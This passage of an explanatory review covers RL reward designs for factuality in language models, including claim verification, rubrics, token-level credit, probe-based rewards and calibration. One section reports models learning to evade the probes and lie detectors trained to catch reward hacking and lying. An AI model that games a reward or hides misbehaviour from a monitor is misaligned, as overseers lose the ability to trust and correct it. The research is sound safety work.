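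The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. When detail had ten times as much weight, the relevance term was no longer enough. The model then wrote 44 supported claims per answer, but its win rate fell to 45.7% and its unsupported claims rose to 17. A larger λ, the weight on detail, makes riskier claims worthwhile. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, another claim needs a 73% chance of being right to raise the expected reward when λ is zero, but only a 65% chance when λ is 0.1.

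The model could also learn to exploit the relevance term, because that term depends on a language model's judgment of an answer. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in training and GPT-4o in the tests, so the higher win rate does not come from fitting the preferences of one judge. Both judges could still share a preference, for example for a confident tone, and only evaluation by human readers could rule that out.

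### Rewarding what an answer should cover

A relevance judge can prefer one answer to another without identifying what the worse one lacks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, propose a separate checklist, or rubric, for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list of points that a good answer should contain, and a third model merges the lists and removes duplicates. Some points are required and others are optional. The coverage score is:

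- 0.8 × (share of required points covered), if any required point is missing;
- 0.8 + 0.2 × (share of optional points covered), if the answer covers every required point. If the rubric has no optional points, the score is 0.8.

Suppose the rubric for Klara Venzel requires her birth, education, teaching career, textbook and death, and lists her marriage and birthplace as optional. A biography that leaves out the textbook scores 0.64, even if it mentions both optional points. One that covers all five required points and her marriage scores 0.9. Adding a long passage about the history of dyes would not raise either score.

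Wang and colleagues measure accuracy with a strict support score, which is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer has support and 0 otherwise. They trained two small models with GRPO and five different rewards. The table gives the results for one of these models, Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Fully supported answers (%) | Rubric coverage (%) | Claims per answer | CL-bench (%) | Creative-writing win rate (%) |
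|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
| Support and coverage | 25.8 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 13.6 | 29.2 |
| Coverage only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 15.9 | 37.6 |

The first three columns show results on questions similar to the training prompts, many of which include a source document. The last two test whether the training affects other tasks. CL-bench uses checklists to score tasks that rely on supplied material, and the creative-writing test compares the model's writing with a fixed baseline.

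When the reward depended only on whether claims were supported, answers became shorter and left out more of what the question required. The effect was larger in the other model, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, whose answers shrank from 19.4 claims to 8.6. In early runs, that model's answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

Chen and colleagues had a different problem with their precision-only reward, which increased the number of supported claims. The formulas explain much of the contrast. Dividing by T + 1 favours longer answers at equal precision, whereas the strict support score is pass-or-fail, so each extra sentence adds another chance for the answer to fail.

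The support-only reward seems to have barely improved the accuracy of individual claims. If each claim were equally likely to be right, independently of the others, the untrained Qwen model's 21.4% pass rate with 16 claims would imply that about 91% of its claims were supported. The same calculation gives 93% for the support-only version and 94% for the coverage-only version, even though the coverage-only version had the fewest fully supported answers. These estimates are rough because the averages combine easy and hard benchmarks. But the paper's training curves also show much smaller changes in claim support than in the other measures, so much of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and coverage reflects the length of the answers.

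Wang and colleagues recommend combining all three signals, with weights of 0.5 for support, 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for relevance. This combination was the only reward that raised support, coverage and scores on both outside tests for both models, although the Llama model's claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 17.8. With the Llama model, fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 38.2% and coverage from 36.4% to 46.1%. Some gains are small, such as Qwen's rise from 12.6% to 13.6% on CL-bench. The coverage measure also favours the rubric rewards, because the same procedure produced the rubrics for training and testing.

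The experiment does not show that rubrics work better than the three-part reward by Chen's team. The version in the table, "support, detail and relevance", replaces that reward's precision term with the strict support score, which is zero whether an answer has one unsupported sentence or twenty. A fair comparison would keep the original precision term and add the rubric to it.

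## Is feedback on each claim better than one verdict on the whole answer?

GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so a low score also penalizes the answer's true claims and a high score also reinforces its false ones. Some researchers therefore train with separate feedback on each claim, while others get good results from one pass-or-fail verdict on the whole answer.

Finer feedback began with human judges. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues that one score for a long text carries little information, and that people struggle to compare two texts with different mixtures of faults. It proposes having people mark where each error is and what kind it is.

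The faulty part of an answer is often tiny. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that errors took up an average of 2.8% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions. Yet about 95% of groups of eight answers included at least one with an error. Penalizing a whole answer for its errors would mostly penalize correct text.

Whole-answer feedback can still work, because some of the misplaced credit cancels out over many answers. A true claim appears in both good and bad answers, so it is sometimes rewarded and sometimes penalized, while a false claim lowers the score of every answer that contains it. But the model needs more answers to learn which claims lowered the score. Feedback on each claim could speed up this learning, though it would rely more on individual verdicts.

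### Checking the steps of reasoning

Several methods check the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) splits this reasoning into atomic claims but averages the verdicts into one reward for the whole text. The final answer earns 2 points if it is right, 1 if the model declines to answer and −1 if it is wrong.

The claim verdicts contributed little. After training that rewarded only the right format, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 74% of 300 SimpleQA questions wrong. That figure was 81% when the claim verdicts were added, 61% when the final-answer reward was added instead, and 58% with both. Amatya and colleagues found that KnowRL's factual reward provided no signal on free-form prompts, because it looks up Wikipedia pages by title and questions don't have titles.

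In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) propose FSPO, a method that checks whether the supplied evidence supports or contradicts each sentence of reasoning, then uses the result to adjust that sentence's advantage. For example, if an answer has an advantage of +0.2, a contradicted sentence in it gets −0.2. If the answer has −0.2, a supported sentence gets +0.2. All other text keeps the answer's advantage.

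FSPO raised a Qwen2.5 model's accuracy at recognising hallucinated answers from 48% to 83%, and Li and Ng found that throughout training it beat a version of GRPO that used averaged verdicts. Competing teams got weaker results with FSPO. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to train another version of the same model, which hallucinated on 18.3% of questions, compared with 14.4% with ordinary GRPO. A Llama model hallucinated less with FSPO than with GRPO but also gave fewer correct answers.

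FaithRL uses a gentler rule that never reverses the feedback. In an above-average answer, it rewards only the steps that the evidence supports, and in a below-average one it penalizes only the unsupported steps.

Gui and colleagues also changed the reward for the final answer. The reward for a right answer equals the model's original error rate, the penalty for a wrong one equals its original accuracy, and a needless refusal gets zero. For a model that starts with 68% right and 16% wrong, a right answer gets +0.16 and a wrong one gets −0.68, so a guess has a positive expected reward only if it has more than an 81% chance of being right. The table shows the effect of each change on Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three sets of questions that require facts from several supplied documents.

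| Training | Correct (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| GRPO with step feedback | 77.8 | 12.0 |
| GRPO with the new final-answer reward | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| Both changes (FaithRL) | 82.4 | 7.3 |

The new final-answer reward cut hallucinations by 5.6 points and step feedback by 2.4. Step feedback was still worth adding, because it removed another 1.5 points of hallucinations and restored most of the lost correct answers. (*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses the name FaithRL for a different method, which compares several continuations of the same opening steps.)

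### Feedback on the words behind a claim

A single sentence can mix true and false claims, so Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, aim the feedback at the words that express each claim. They also try to estimate whether each verdict deserves trust. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into claims and records which words each claim came from.
2. A verifier compares each claim with the supplied passages and returns a score h from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). FARCA converts it to r = 2h − 1, which runs from −1 to +1.
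3. FARCA removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. The change in r, called Δ, shows how much the verdict depended on that sentence.
4. A weight w = σ((Δ − 0.16) ÷ 0.2) turns this change into a number between 0 and 1, using the same function σ as DPO.
5. The words behind the claim receive a new advantage, where A is the advantage of the whole answer:

new advantage = (1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

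Words that belong to no claim keep the advantage A, and words shared by several claims get the average across those claims. The reward for the whole answer also includes the average of w × r over its claims.

The removal test takes away the key evidence and checks whether the verifier's verdict changes. If it doesn't, the verifier may be reacting to the wording of the claim. In a pilot study, Xie and colleagues compared three verifiers, including MiniCheck, with human labels. All three were more accurate on claims where removing the evidence changed the score more.

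Suppose the reasoning in an above-average answer (A = +0.2) includes the false claim about Venzel's medal, and the verifier gives that claim a score of 0.1. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Supplied evidence | Score after removal | Δ | w | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the medal's winners, without Venzel | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.15 |
| Nothing about the medal | 0.1 | 0 | 0.31 | +0.09 |

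In the first case, training makes the claim about the medal less likely while reinforcing the rest of the answer. In the second, it reinforces the medal claim too, but less than the rest. FARCA is therefore much better at correcting claims that the evidence contradicts than at correcting pure inventions, which often have no relevant evidence to remove.

Xie and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,500 maths problems. The table below shows the models' average scores on four hallucination tests, where higher is better. GRPO here rewards only the format and the final answer.

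| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| GRPO | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| KnowRL | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| FSPO | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| FaithRL | 23.6 | 18.4 |
| FARCA | 25.4 | 20.6 |

FARCA did best on both models, but GRPO without any fact-checking achieved most of the improvement. Qwen's average fell by 1.0 point when FARCA spread the feedback over whole sentences, and by 0.9 when it gave every verdict full weight. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

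A larger gain on mathematics makes the results harder to interpret. FARCA scored 63% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, compared with 53% for GRPO on the same training data and 55% for GRPO on maths alone. But FARCA was trained on maths problems with ordinary GRPO, without fact checks, so the runs may have differed in something besides how accurately they assigned credit for facts.

Verdicts can also differ in importance. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. This should stop a model from diluting its errors by restating true claims. It then weights each remaining claim by how closely it matches the content of the answer. A method could combine this weight, which addresses padding, with FARCA's, which addresses the verifier's mistakes.

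### Shifting probability within an answer

FSPO, FaithRL and FARCA all scale their feedback by the answer's advantage, so they provide none when every answer in a group earns the same reward. BALTO avoids this problem by setting the advantage of each token directly:

- −1 for a token that makes a claim wrong;
- (number of wrong tokens ÷ number of supported tokens) for a token in a supported claim;
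- 0 for everything else.

BALTO makes the rewards and penalties within an answer add up to zero. If an answer has 4 wrong tokens and 80 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05, which offsets the total penalty of 4 on the wrong tokens. An answer without errors gets no feedback, so training doesn't encourage the model to add safe facts. BALTO also looks for the smallest wrong part of a claim. If an answer gives the wrong percentage for a fall in revenue, BALTO penalizes only the percentage.

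Li and colleagues compared BALTO with other methods using the same verifier and the same starting model, Qwen3-8B. RAGTruth contains tasks such as answering from supplied documents, and FinLLM-Eval contains financial questions. For each dataset, the table gives the share of answers with no errors and the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer.

| Training | RAGTruth: no errors (%) | RAGTruth: as many claims (%) | FinLLM-Eval: no errors (%) | FinLLM-Eval: as many claims (%) |
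|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | – | 34.6 | – |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 89.8 | 55.6 | 90.2 | 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| FSPO | 73.1 | 84.9 | 59.4 | 82.0 |
| BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |

BALTO produced the most error-free answers, but a simple reward for the share of correct claims came within a point of it on the financial questions. The pass-or-fail reward shortened answers the most. FSPO kept more of the content but left many more errors.

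The verifier used in training also scored these results, so a separate judge provides better evidence of a real advantage. That judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, preferred BALTO's answers to those of every other reinforcement-learning method on both tests. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, the judge preferred the share-of-claims version to BALTO on financial questions 58% of the time.

Locating the error precisely seems to matter. When BALTO penalised the whole of each false claim, the share of error-free financial answers fell from 92.5% to 82.4%. The method is also sensitive to false alarms. Ignoring 20% of the wrong tokens lowered the share to 87.5%, while marking 20% of the supported tokens as wrong lowered it to 76.5%. Supported tokens far outnumber wrong ones, so the second test mislabelled many more tokens. Even so, the result is a concern for training with verifiers such as VeriScore, which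 mostly err by rejecting supported claims.

Li and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that BALTO's updates vary less than GRPO's if the number of wrong tokens is below half the square root of the answer's length in tokens. For a 1,000-token answer, that limit is about 16, but an answer with the average share of errors would have 28 wrong tokens, so the guarantee would not apply. In their measurements on RAGTruth, BALTO's updates were still much smaller and steadier than those of the whole-answer methods.

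### One verdict without any splitting

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead gives one verdict on the whole answer. Its reward, Binary RAR, is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. (Tong Chen led this work, and Xilun Chen led the work on the three-part reward.)

Before training, the researchers save up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and Qwen3-32B reads them together with the whole answer. No model splits the answer into claims, so scoring runs two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

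The reward gives the model little reason to pad its answers, because extra true statements cannot raise a score that is already 1 or make up for an error. A true claim that the documents don't mention doesn't lower the score, whereas VeriScore would count it as unsupported. A model can also pass by saying it doesn't know.

The table compares Binary RAR with other ways of training the same models. The hallucination rate is the share of unsupported claims in long answers, averaged over two sets of prompts. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges answers to everyday requests against a baseline's answers, and higher scores are better.

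| Training | Qwen3-8B: hallucination rate (%) | Qwen3-8B: AlpacaEval (%) | Qwen3-4B: hallucination rate (%) | Qwen3-4B: AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 54.7 | 66.2 | 41.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO with VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 38.4 |
| GRPO with Binary RAR | 37.5 | 53.9 | 37.7 | 43.0 |

On the 8B model, the VeriScore and Binary RAR versions of GRPO reduced hallucinations by similar amounts, but only the VeriScore version became much less helpful. In biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5. The model also learned to decline short questions more often.

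The comparison may have been unfair to the VeriScore reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues don't describe a relevance term in it, and Xilun Chen's team had already found that a precision reward without such a term makes answers less helpful. Training with the VeriScore reward also stopped after 1,000 steps to protect the model's other skills, while the other reinforcement-learning runs typically lasted 2,000.

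### The price of all or nothing

Binary RAR puts long answers at a disadvantage, as does the strict support score that Wang and colleagues used. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with 14 claims is entirely correct 49% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. Adding a claim can never raise the expected reward, however likely the claim is to be correct.

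If an answer passes only when every claim is correct, even ideal training would shorten answers. By the formula behind DPO, a 0-or-1 reward multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so passing answers keep their original proportions to one another. Suppose a model writes 14-claim and 30-claim biographies equally often, with 95% accuracy per claim. Among the biographies that pass, the short ones outnumber the long ones by 2.3 to 1. At 80% accuracy, the ratio is about 36 to 1.

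A low pass rate also gives the model less to learn from. Chen, Asai and colleagues used groups of eight answers, and a group provides no feedback if all eight fail. If each answer made 30 claims with 95% accuracy, this would happen about 14% of the time. At 80% accuracy, it would happen 99% of the time.

Binary RAR reduces the problem by counting only contradictions. In the annotations for *VERISCORE*, search results failed to support 45% of claims but contradicted less than 3%. At those rates, an answer with 30 claims would almost never pass if every claim needed support, but would pass about 42% of the time if it only had to avoid contradictions.

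The reward does not preserve detail, so the drift penalty must do so. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty's strength, β, to 0.001 in one experiment, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Their main experiments used 0.001 for the 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B model, so developers may need to tune β for each model.

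They also tried three other rewards:

- a pass for any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5;
- the share of claims that the evidence does not contradict;
- a factuality rating from 0 to 10 for the whole answer.

All three made answers less helpful. In the second case, the model added true but less relevant statements. These results suggest that counting contradictions, using a pass mark and reading the answer whole are each not enough on their own. But a pass mark of half the claims is much looser than Binary RAR's rule. The missing test is a claim-by-claim check that fails the answer if it finds any contradiction. If that worked as well as Binary RAR, the strict rule would explain Binary RAR's success. If it did worse, splitting the answer into claims would be part of the problem.

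### What a fair comparison would need

The case for fine feedback and the case for coarse feedback come from different kinds of experiment.

| Method | Model size (billions of parameters) | Main test | What receives its own feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL | 7–14 | Short questions, answered from memory | The whole answer |
| FSPO | 7–8 | Hallucination tests and maths | Sentences of reasoning |
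| FaithRL | 7–8 | Questions with supplied documents | Steps of reasoning |
| FARCA | 3 | Hallucination tests and maths | Words behind each claim |
| BALTO | 4–8 | Tasks with supplied documents | Wrong and supported words |
| Binary RAR | 4–8 | Long answers from memory, and short questions | The whole answer |

BALTO provides the best evidence for finer feedback because it held the verifier and the starting model constant. Its result applies to tasks with reference documents, where a verifier can often identify exactly which number is wrong. None of the table's methods with finer feedback was tested mainly on long answers from memory, where evidence is less complete and verdicts are less reliable. For those answers, Binary RAR is the better-supported choice, and it takes less compute to run.

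BALTO's pass-or-fail comparison is not a test of Binary RAR, because it differs in two ways that would each tend to shorten answers. It failed an answer for any unsupported claim as well as any contradiction, and the training objective in the paper has no drift penalty.

A direct test would train the same model on the same prompts, with the same documents and verifier, and change one feature at a time. It would compare whole-answer feedback with feedback on each claim twice, once counting every unsupported claim as an error and once counting only contradictions. The drift penalty would need to be tuned separately for each version, since a setting that works for one reward can fail with another. Each version would also need several runs to show how much the results vary by chance. People or a different verifier should judge the answers, and the researchers should report correct claims, wrong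 claims and coverage separately, because a hallucination rate alone would favour whichever method made the model write least.

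## Can signals from the model itself replace the outside checker?

Most of the rewards described so far rely on evidence from outside the model, which is slow and expensive to gather during online training. A model's internal activity may differ between recalling a fact and making up a detail. If so, developers could pay for fact-checking once, use the results to learn how to recognise the difference, and then use that signal as the reward.

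The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled the details, and the probes learned to predict its labels. On answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an 87% chance of scoring a false detail above a true one. A version that also made small changes to the model reached 90%, compared with 71% for semantic entropy. The better probe caught 72% of false details while wrongly flagging 10% of true ones.

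The probes learn the mistakes in their labels. When the researchers planted errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The method is also weaker on false connections between real things, such as a claim that a real chemist won a real medal she never received.

These probes may not mainly detect the writer's doubt. A probe attached to one model worked almost as well on text written by another model, without access to the second model's activations. The probe must therefore respond partly to how the model reading the text represents it.

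### How RLFR works

In February 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used probes to provide a training reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) calls the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) and tests it on Google's Gemma 3 12B.

To train the probes, they had Gemma answer about 21,000 prompts from LongFact++, a larger version of LongFact built by Obeso's team. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from the answers, checked each one twice with web search, and found 23% of them unsupported. Gemma then tried to repair those claims, and Gemini graded the repairs. Four probes were trained to reproduce Gemini's judgments, two for finding false claims and two for grading repairs.

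Training then repeats these steps:

1. Gemma writes a long answer.
2. One probe marks where each claim begins and ends. Another estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags it at 70% or more.
3. Gemma decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short passage to match. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
4. A reward probe scores each attempt. One probe handles corrections and another handles retractions, and both read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text.
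5. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

The reward for correcting a claim is the probe's estimate of the chance that the correction fixed the error, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. The reward for retracting a claim is at most about 0.62, because retracting is easier than correcting. The original Gemma also judges the wording, and vague attempts get a reward of 0 while unreadable ones get −0.2. Maintaining a claim also gets 0, even if the claim was true.

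### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduces hallucinations by 58%. The table breaks down this figure, with results on 999 new prompts averaged over three training runs.

| Setting | Unsupported claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma, without interventions | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained Gemma, with corrections and retractions placed in the running text | 9.6 | 35 |
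| The same answers, counting repaired claims as resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

The first 10 points come from the changed model alone. It still made about 63 claims per answer, so it did not improve by writing less. The other 48 points require the probes to keep running while the model answers users.

The largest part of the reduction comes from what the model writes after an intervention. Once it has corrected a claim, it no longer builds on the error, and the correction may also make it more careful. Much of this effect needs no reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary, reports a 24.9-point reduction for the original Gemma when probes identified where to intervene.

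When repaired claims are counted, the original Gemma with probes achieved a total reduction of about 31%, so RLFR's training and selection added about 27 points to reach 58%. Ordinary training on the reward probes' data achieved a 39% reduction in a single run. The 58% depends on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each intervention, but the paper's results imply that one attempt would give about 57%.

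The last 13 points are a net figure. Per answer, the interventions resolved 3.1 false claims but wrongly changed or withdrew 0.9 true ones. Of the false claims the probes caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. The score counts a retraction as resolving the error, although a reader looking for a date, for example, would still not have the right one.

The 7.4 remaining errors consist of about 4.2 false claims that the probes missed, 2.3 false claims that the model mishandled, and the 0.9 true claims that were damaged. The detection probe had looked better in validation, where it had a 94% chance of ranking a false claim above a true one. In the full system, 85% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 56% of the false claims.

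The damage to true claims comes from the reward. Before training, Gemma maintained more than a third of the true claims that the probe wrongly flagged. Afterwards it maintained almost none, because training had never rewarded it for doing so.

The interventions disrupted the text in about 3% of answers. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model corrected a false detail but later wrote that it did not know of any such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

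### What the probes save

Calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or about 90 times as much per rewarded intervention. That estimate includes only search fees, at $35 per thousand requests.

It also leaves out the cost of preparing the probes. Gemini checked 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 repairs. If each batch and each repair took one search request, this work would cost about $58,000 at the same price. With that included, a single training run would be about six times cheaper than using Gemini throughout. The saving grows if developers reuse the probes.

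Asking the model to grade itself would be easier to set up, but it worked less well than using probes. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 possible interventions for each flagged claim, then chose one using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings. The probes' choices resolved 34% of the false claims, compared with 22% for choices based on Gemma's ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made it hallucinate more. The activations evidently contained information that Gemma did not use well when rating its own work.

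### Rewarding facts the model already knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu, September 2025) presents KLCF, a method that takes its signal from the model's answers instead of its activations. It aims to make a model state more of what it knows and less of what it doesn't.

Before training, the base model answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims, and another model checks them against a copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims also train a small truthfulness model, which later scores any claim from 0 to 1 without looking anything up.

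During training, each checklist fact is consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The reward has three factual parts:

- recall = consistent ÷ (consistent + contradicted + missing)
- precision = consistent ÷ (consistent + contradicted)
- truthfulness = the average score of all claims in the answer

reward = κ × recall + γ × precision + μ × truthfulness + terms for general quality, length and format

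The preferred weights are κ = γ = 0.25 and μ = 0.5. Suppose Klara Venzel's checklist has five facts, and a biography states three correctly, contradicts one and omits one. Its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 0.75. If its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.8, the factual part of the reward is 0.74.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, trained with GRPO from the base model. Recall on LongWiki, a set of long-answer questions from HalluLens, is measured against a target of 32 supported claims. The win rate compares answers with the base model's.

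| Reward | FActScore on biographies (%) | LongWiki recall (%) | LongWiki precision (%) | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8 | 66.1 | 43.5 | – |
| FActScore | 54.8 | 53.2 | 47.3 | 54.7 |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 67.8 | 42.4 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 36.9 | 72.4 | 36.8 |
| Full KLCF | 61.2 | 68.1 | 55.2 | 94.6 |

With the truthfulness reward alone, the model became much more accurate but left out a lot. The checklist alone barely improved accuracy. Together they raised precision by about 12 points on LongWiki without reducing recall.

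KLCF improved accuracy less for a version of Qwen that developers had already trained as an assistant, and mainly led it to include more facts. The model's recall on LongFact rose from 41.2% to 68.6%, while its precision rose from 78.8% to 80.8% and its FActScore from 61.1% to 65.0%.

After about 20 hours of preparation, computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. The tradeoff is that the checklist can only include facts that the base model produced in its eight attempts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the model's existing knowledge could reinforce its mistakes. Checking against Wikipedia keeps refuted claims off the checklist, but during training the truthfulness model has to judge everything else without evidence.

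### When the model is confidently wrong

Internal signals are least useful for errors that the model produces in the same way as correct facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of error in short factual completions. One occurs when the model has learned nothing about the subject, such as giving Portland as Brenda Johnston's birthplace. The other comes from a strong learned association, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace.

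To separate the two, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as association-driven. They trained probes to tell each kind of error from correct answers. On Llama 3 8B, the best probe had a 93% chance of scoring a guess above a correct answer, but only a 69% chance of scoring an association-driven error above one. The probability the model gave to its own answer was no better than chance at detecting association-driven errors.

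Errors driven by associations made up 16% of all of Llama's errors in the study and about 29% of its errors about the most popular subjects. Training the model to decline also worked less well on these errors. After training, it declined 82% of new questions that had led to guesses, but only 33% of those that had led to false associations.

These results come from short prompts and from probes with only 2,000 training examples, so Goodfire's probes may do better. But a reward based on a probe with this blind spot would mostly remove hesitant errors, leaving errors that are harder to detect with such probes. Cheang and colleagues recommend measuring detection separately for the two kinds of error, which would show how much RLFR has this problem.

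### Does training against a probe spoil it?

A model trained against a probe can learn to evade it without behaving any better. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, penalised a small Qwen model whenever a probe detected cheating on programming tasks. The model first learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed. Later, its activations also changed so that the probe responded less.

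A probe's accuracy before training did not predict how well it would work. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate, because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to exploit.

Goodfire's main safeguard is the frozen copy of Gemma. The trained model can change its own activations, but the reward depends on how the frozen copy processes the text. This blocks the second kind of evasion during training but not the first, because the trained model could still find wording that the reward probes overrate.

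The results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. Gemini, not the probes, graded the final interventions. The share of correctly flagged errors that the model fixed or properly retracted, with one attempt per error, rose from 17% to 52%. Gemini had also supplied the probes' training labels, so the model could have learned to exploit mistakes that Gemini and the probes share. The team checked more than 500 examples of Gemini's work by hand to look for such problems.

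The probes also kept working on the trained model's activations. The detection probe caught 61% of false claims in the trained model's uninterrupted answers, compared with 62% in the original Gemma's. The reward probes chose equally good interventions whether they ran on the original model's activations or the trained model's. Prasad and colleagues caution that this could change with training beyond their 360 steps.

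Other experiments show that the outcome depends on the training method. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a lie detector to help label the training data. Some GRPO runs produced models that lied in more than 85% of answers, while DPO kept the rate below 25% with realistic detectors. With a more sensitive detector or a stronger drift penalty, GRPO produced honest models too. The test was harsher than RLFR's because an undetected lie earned twice the reward of a truthful answer.

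A broader criticism of Goodfire, *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, warns that any tool for reading a model's internal activity will degrade if developers train against it. Developers would then lose an independent way to check the model, because a probe that detects nothing could mean that the model has improved or that it has learned to hide the problem. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the studies by Wong's and Obeso's teams, argues that researchers should measure this risk instead of avoiding the subject. He worries more about repeatedly retraining a probe during training than about using a frozen one, since retraining could teach the model to be hard to probe at all.

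Developers can check factual claims independently, which they can't do for hidden intentions. They can keep web search out of the reward and use it to test a sample of the trained model's answers, which costs far less than searching at every training step.

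## Does the training make models better calibrated or only more silent?

A model can make fewer false claims by knowing more or by saying less. Training on claim verdicts probably teaches it few new facts, so the benefit depends on how well it selects claims to omit. Published results show that trained models choose what to leave out much better than chance. There is less evidence that they become better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matches how often they are right.

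Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster. Of all the days on which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70%. The same test works for claims. Suppose a model makes 100 claims and gives each a confidence of 90% or 60%:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 18 | 45% | 15 points |

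This model is overconfident. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of claims, is 0.15. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right claim, 0 for a wrong one), is 0.23. Lower is better for both.

Now suppose the model leaves out the 40 claims it was less sure of. Its precision rises from 63% to 75%, but its ECE is still 0.15, because it still gives 90% confidence to claims that are right 75% of the time. The Brier score falls to 0.21 even though no confidence has changed, so a lower Brier score can result from leaving out claims rather than from better calibration.

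Training could teach a model three separate skills:

- **Stating a confidence for each claim.** The numbers have to be right, so this requires calibration.
- **Leaving out claims it doubts.** The model only has to rank true claims above false ones and pick a cut-off.
- **Declining whole questions.** This also needs only a ranking and a cut-off, but for questions.

A model can make fewer errors by declining to answer, even if it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it would get 80 of 100 questions wrong but declines half of the questions at random, it will make about 40 errors. Its accuracy on the questions it answers stays at about 20%, so researchers need to report that figure too.

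### Why guessing pays

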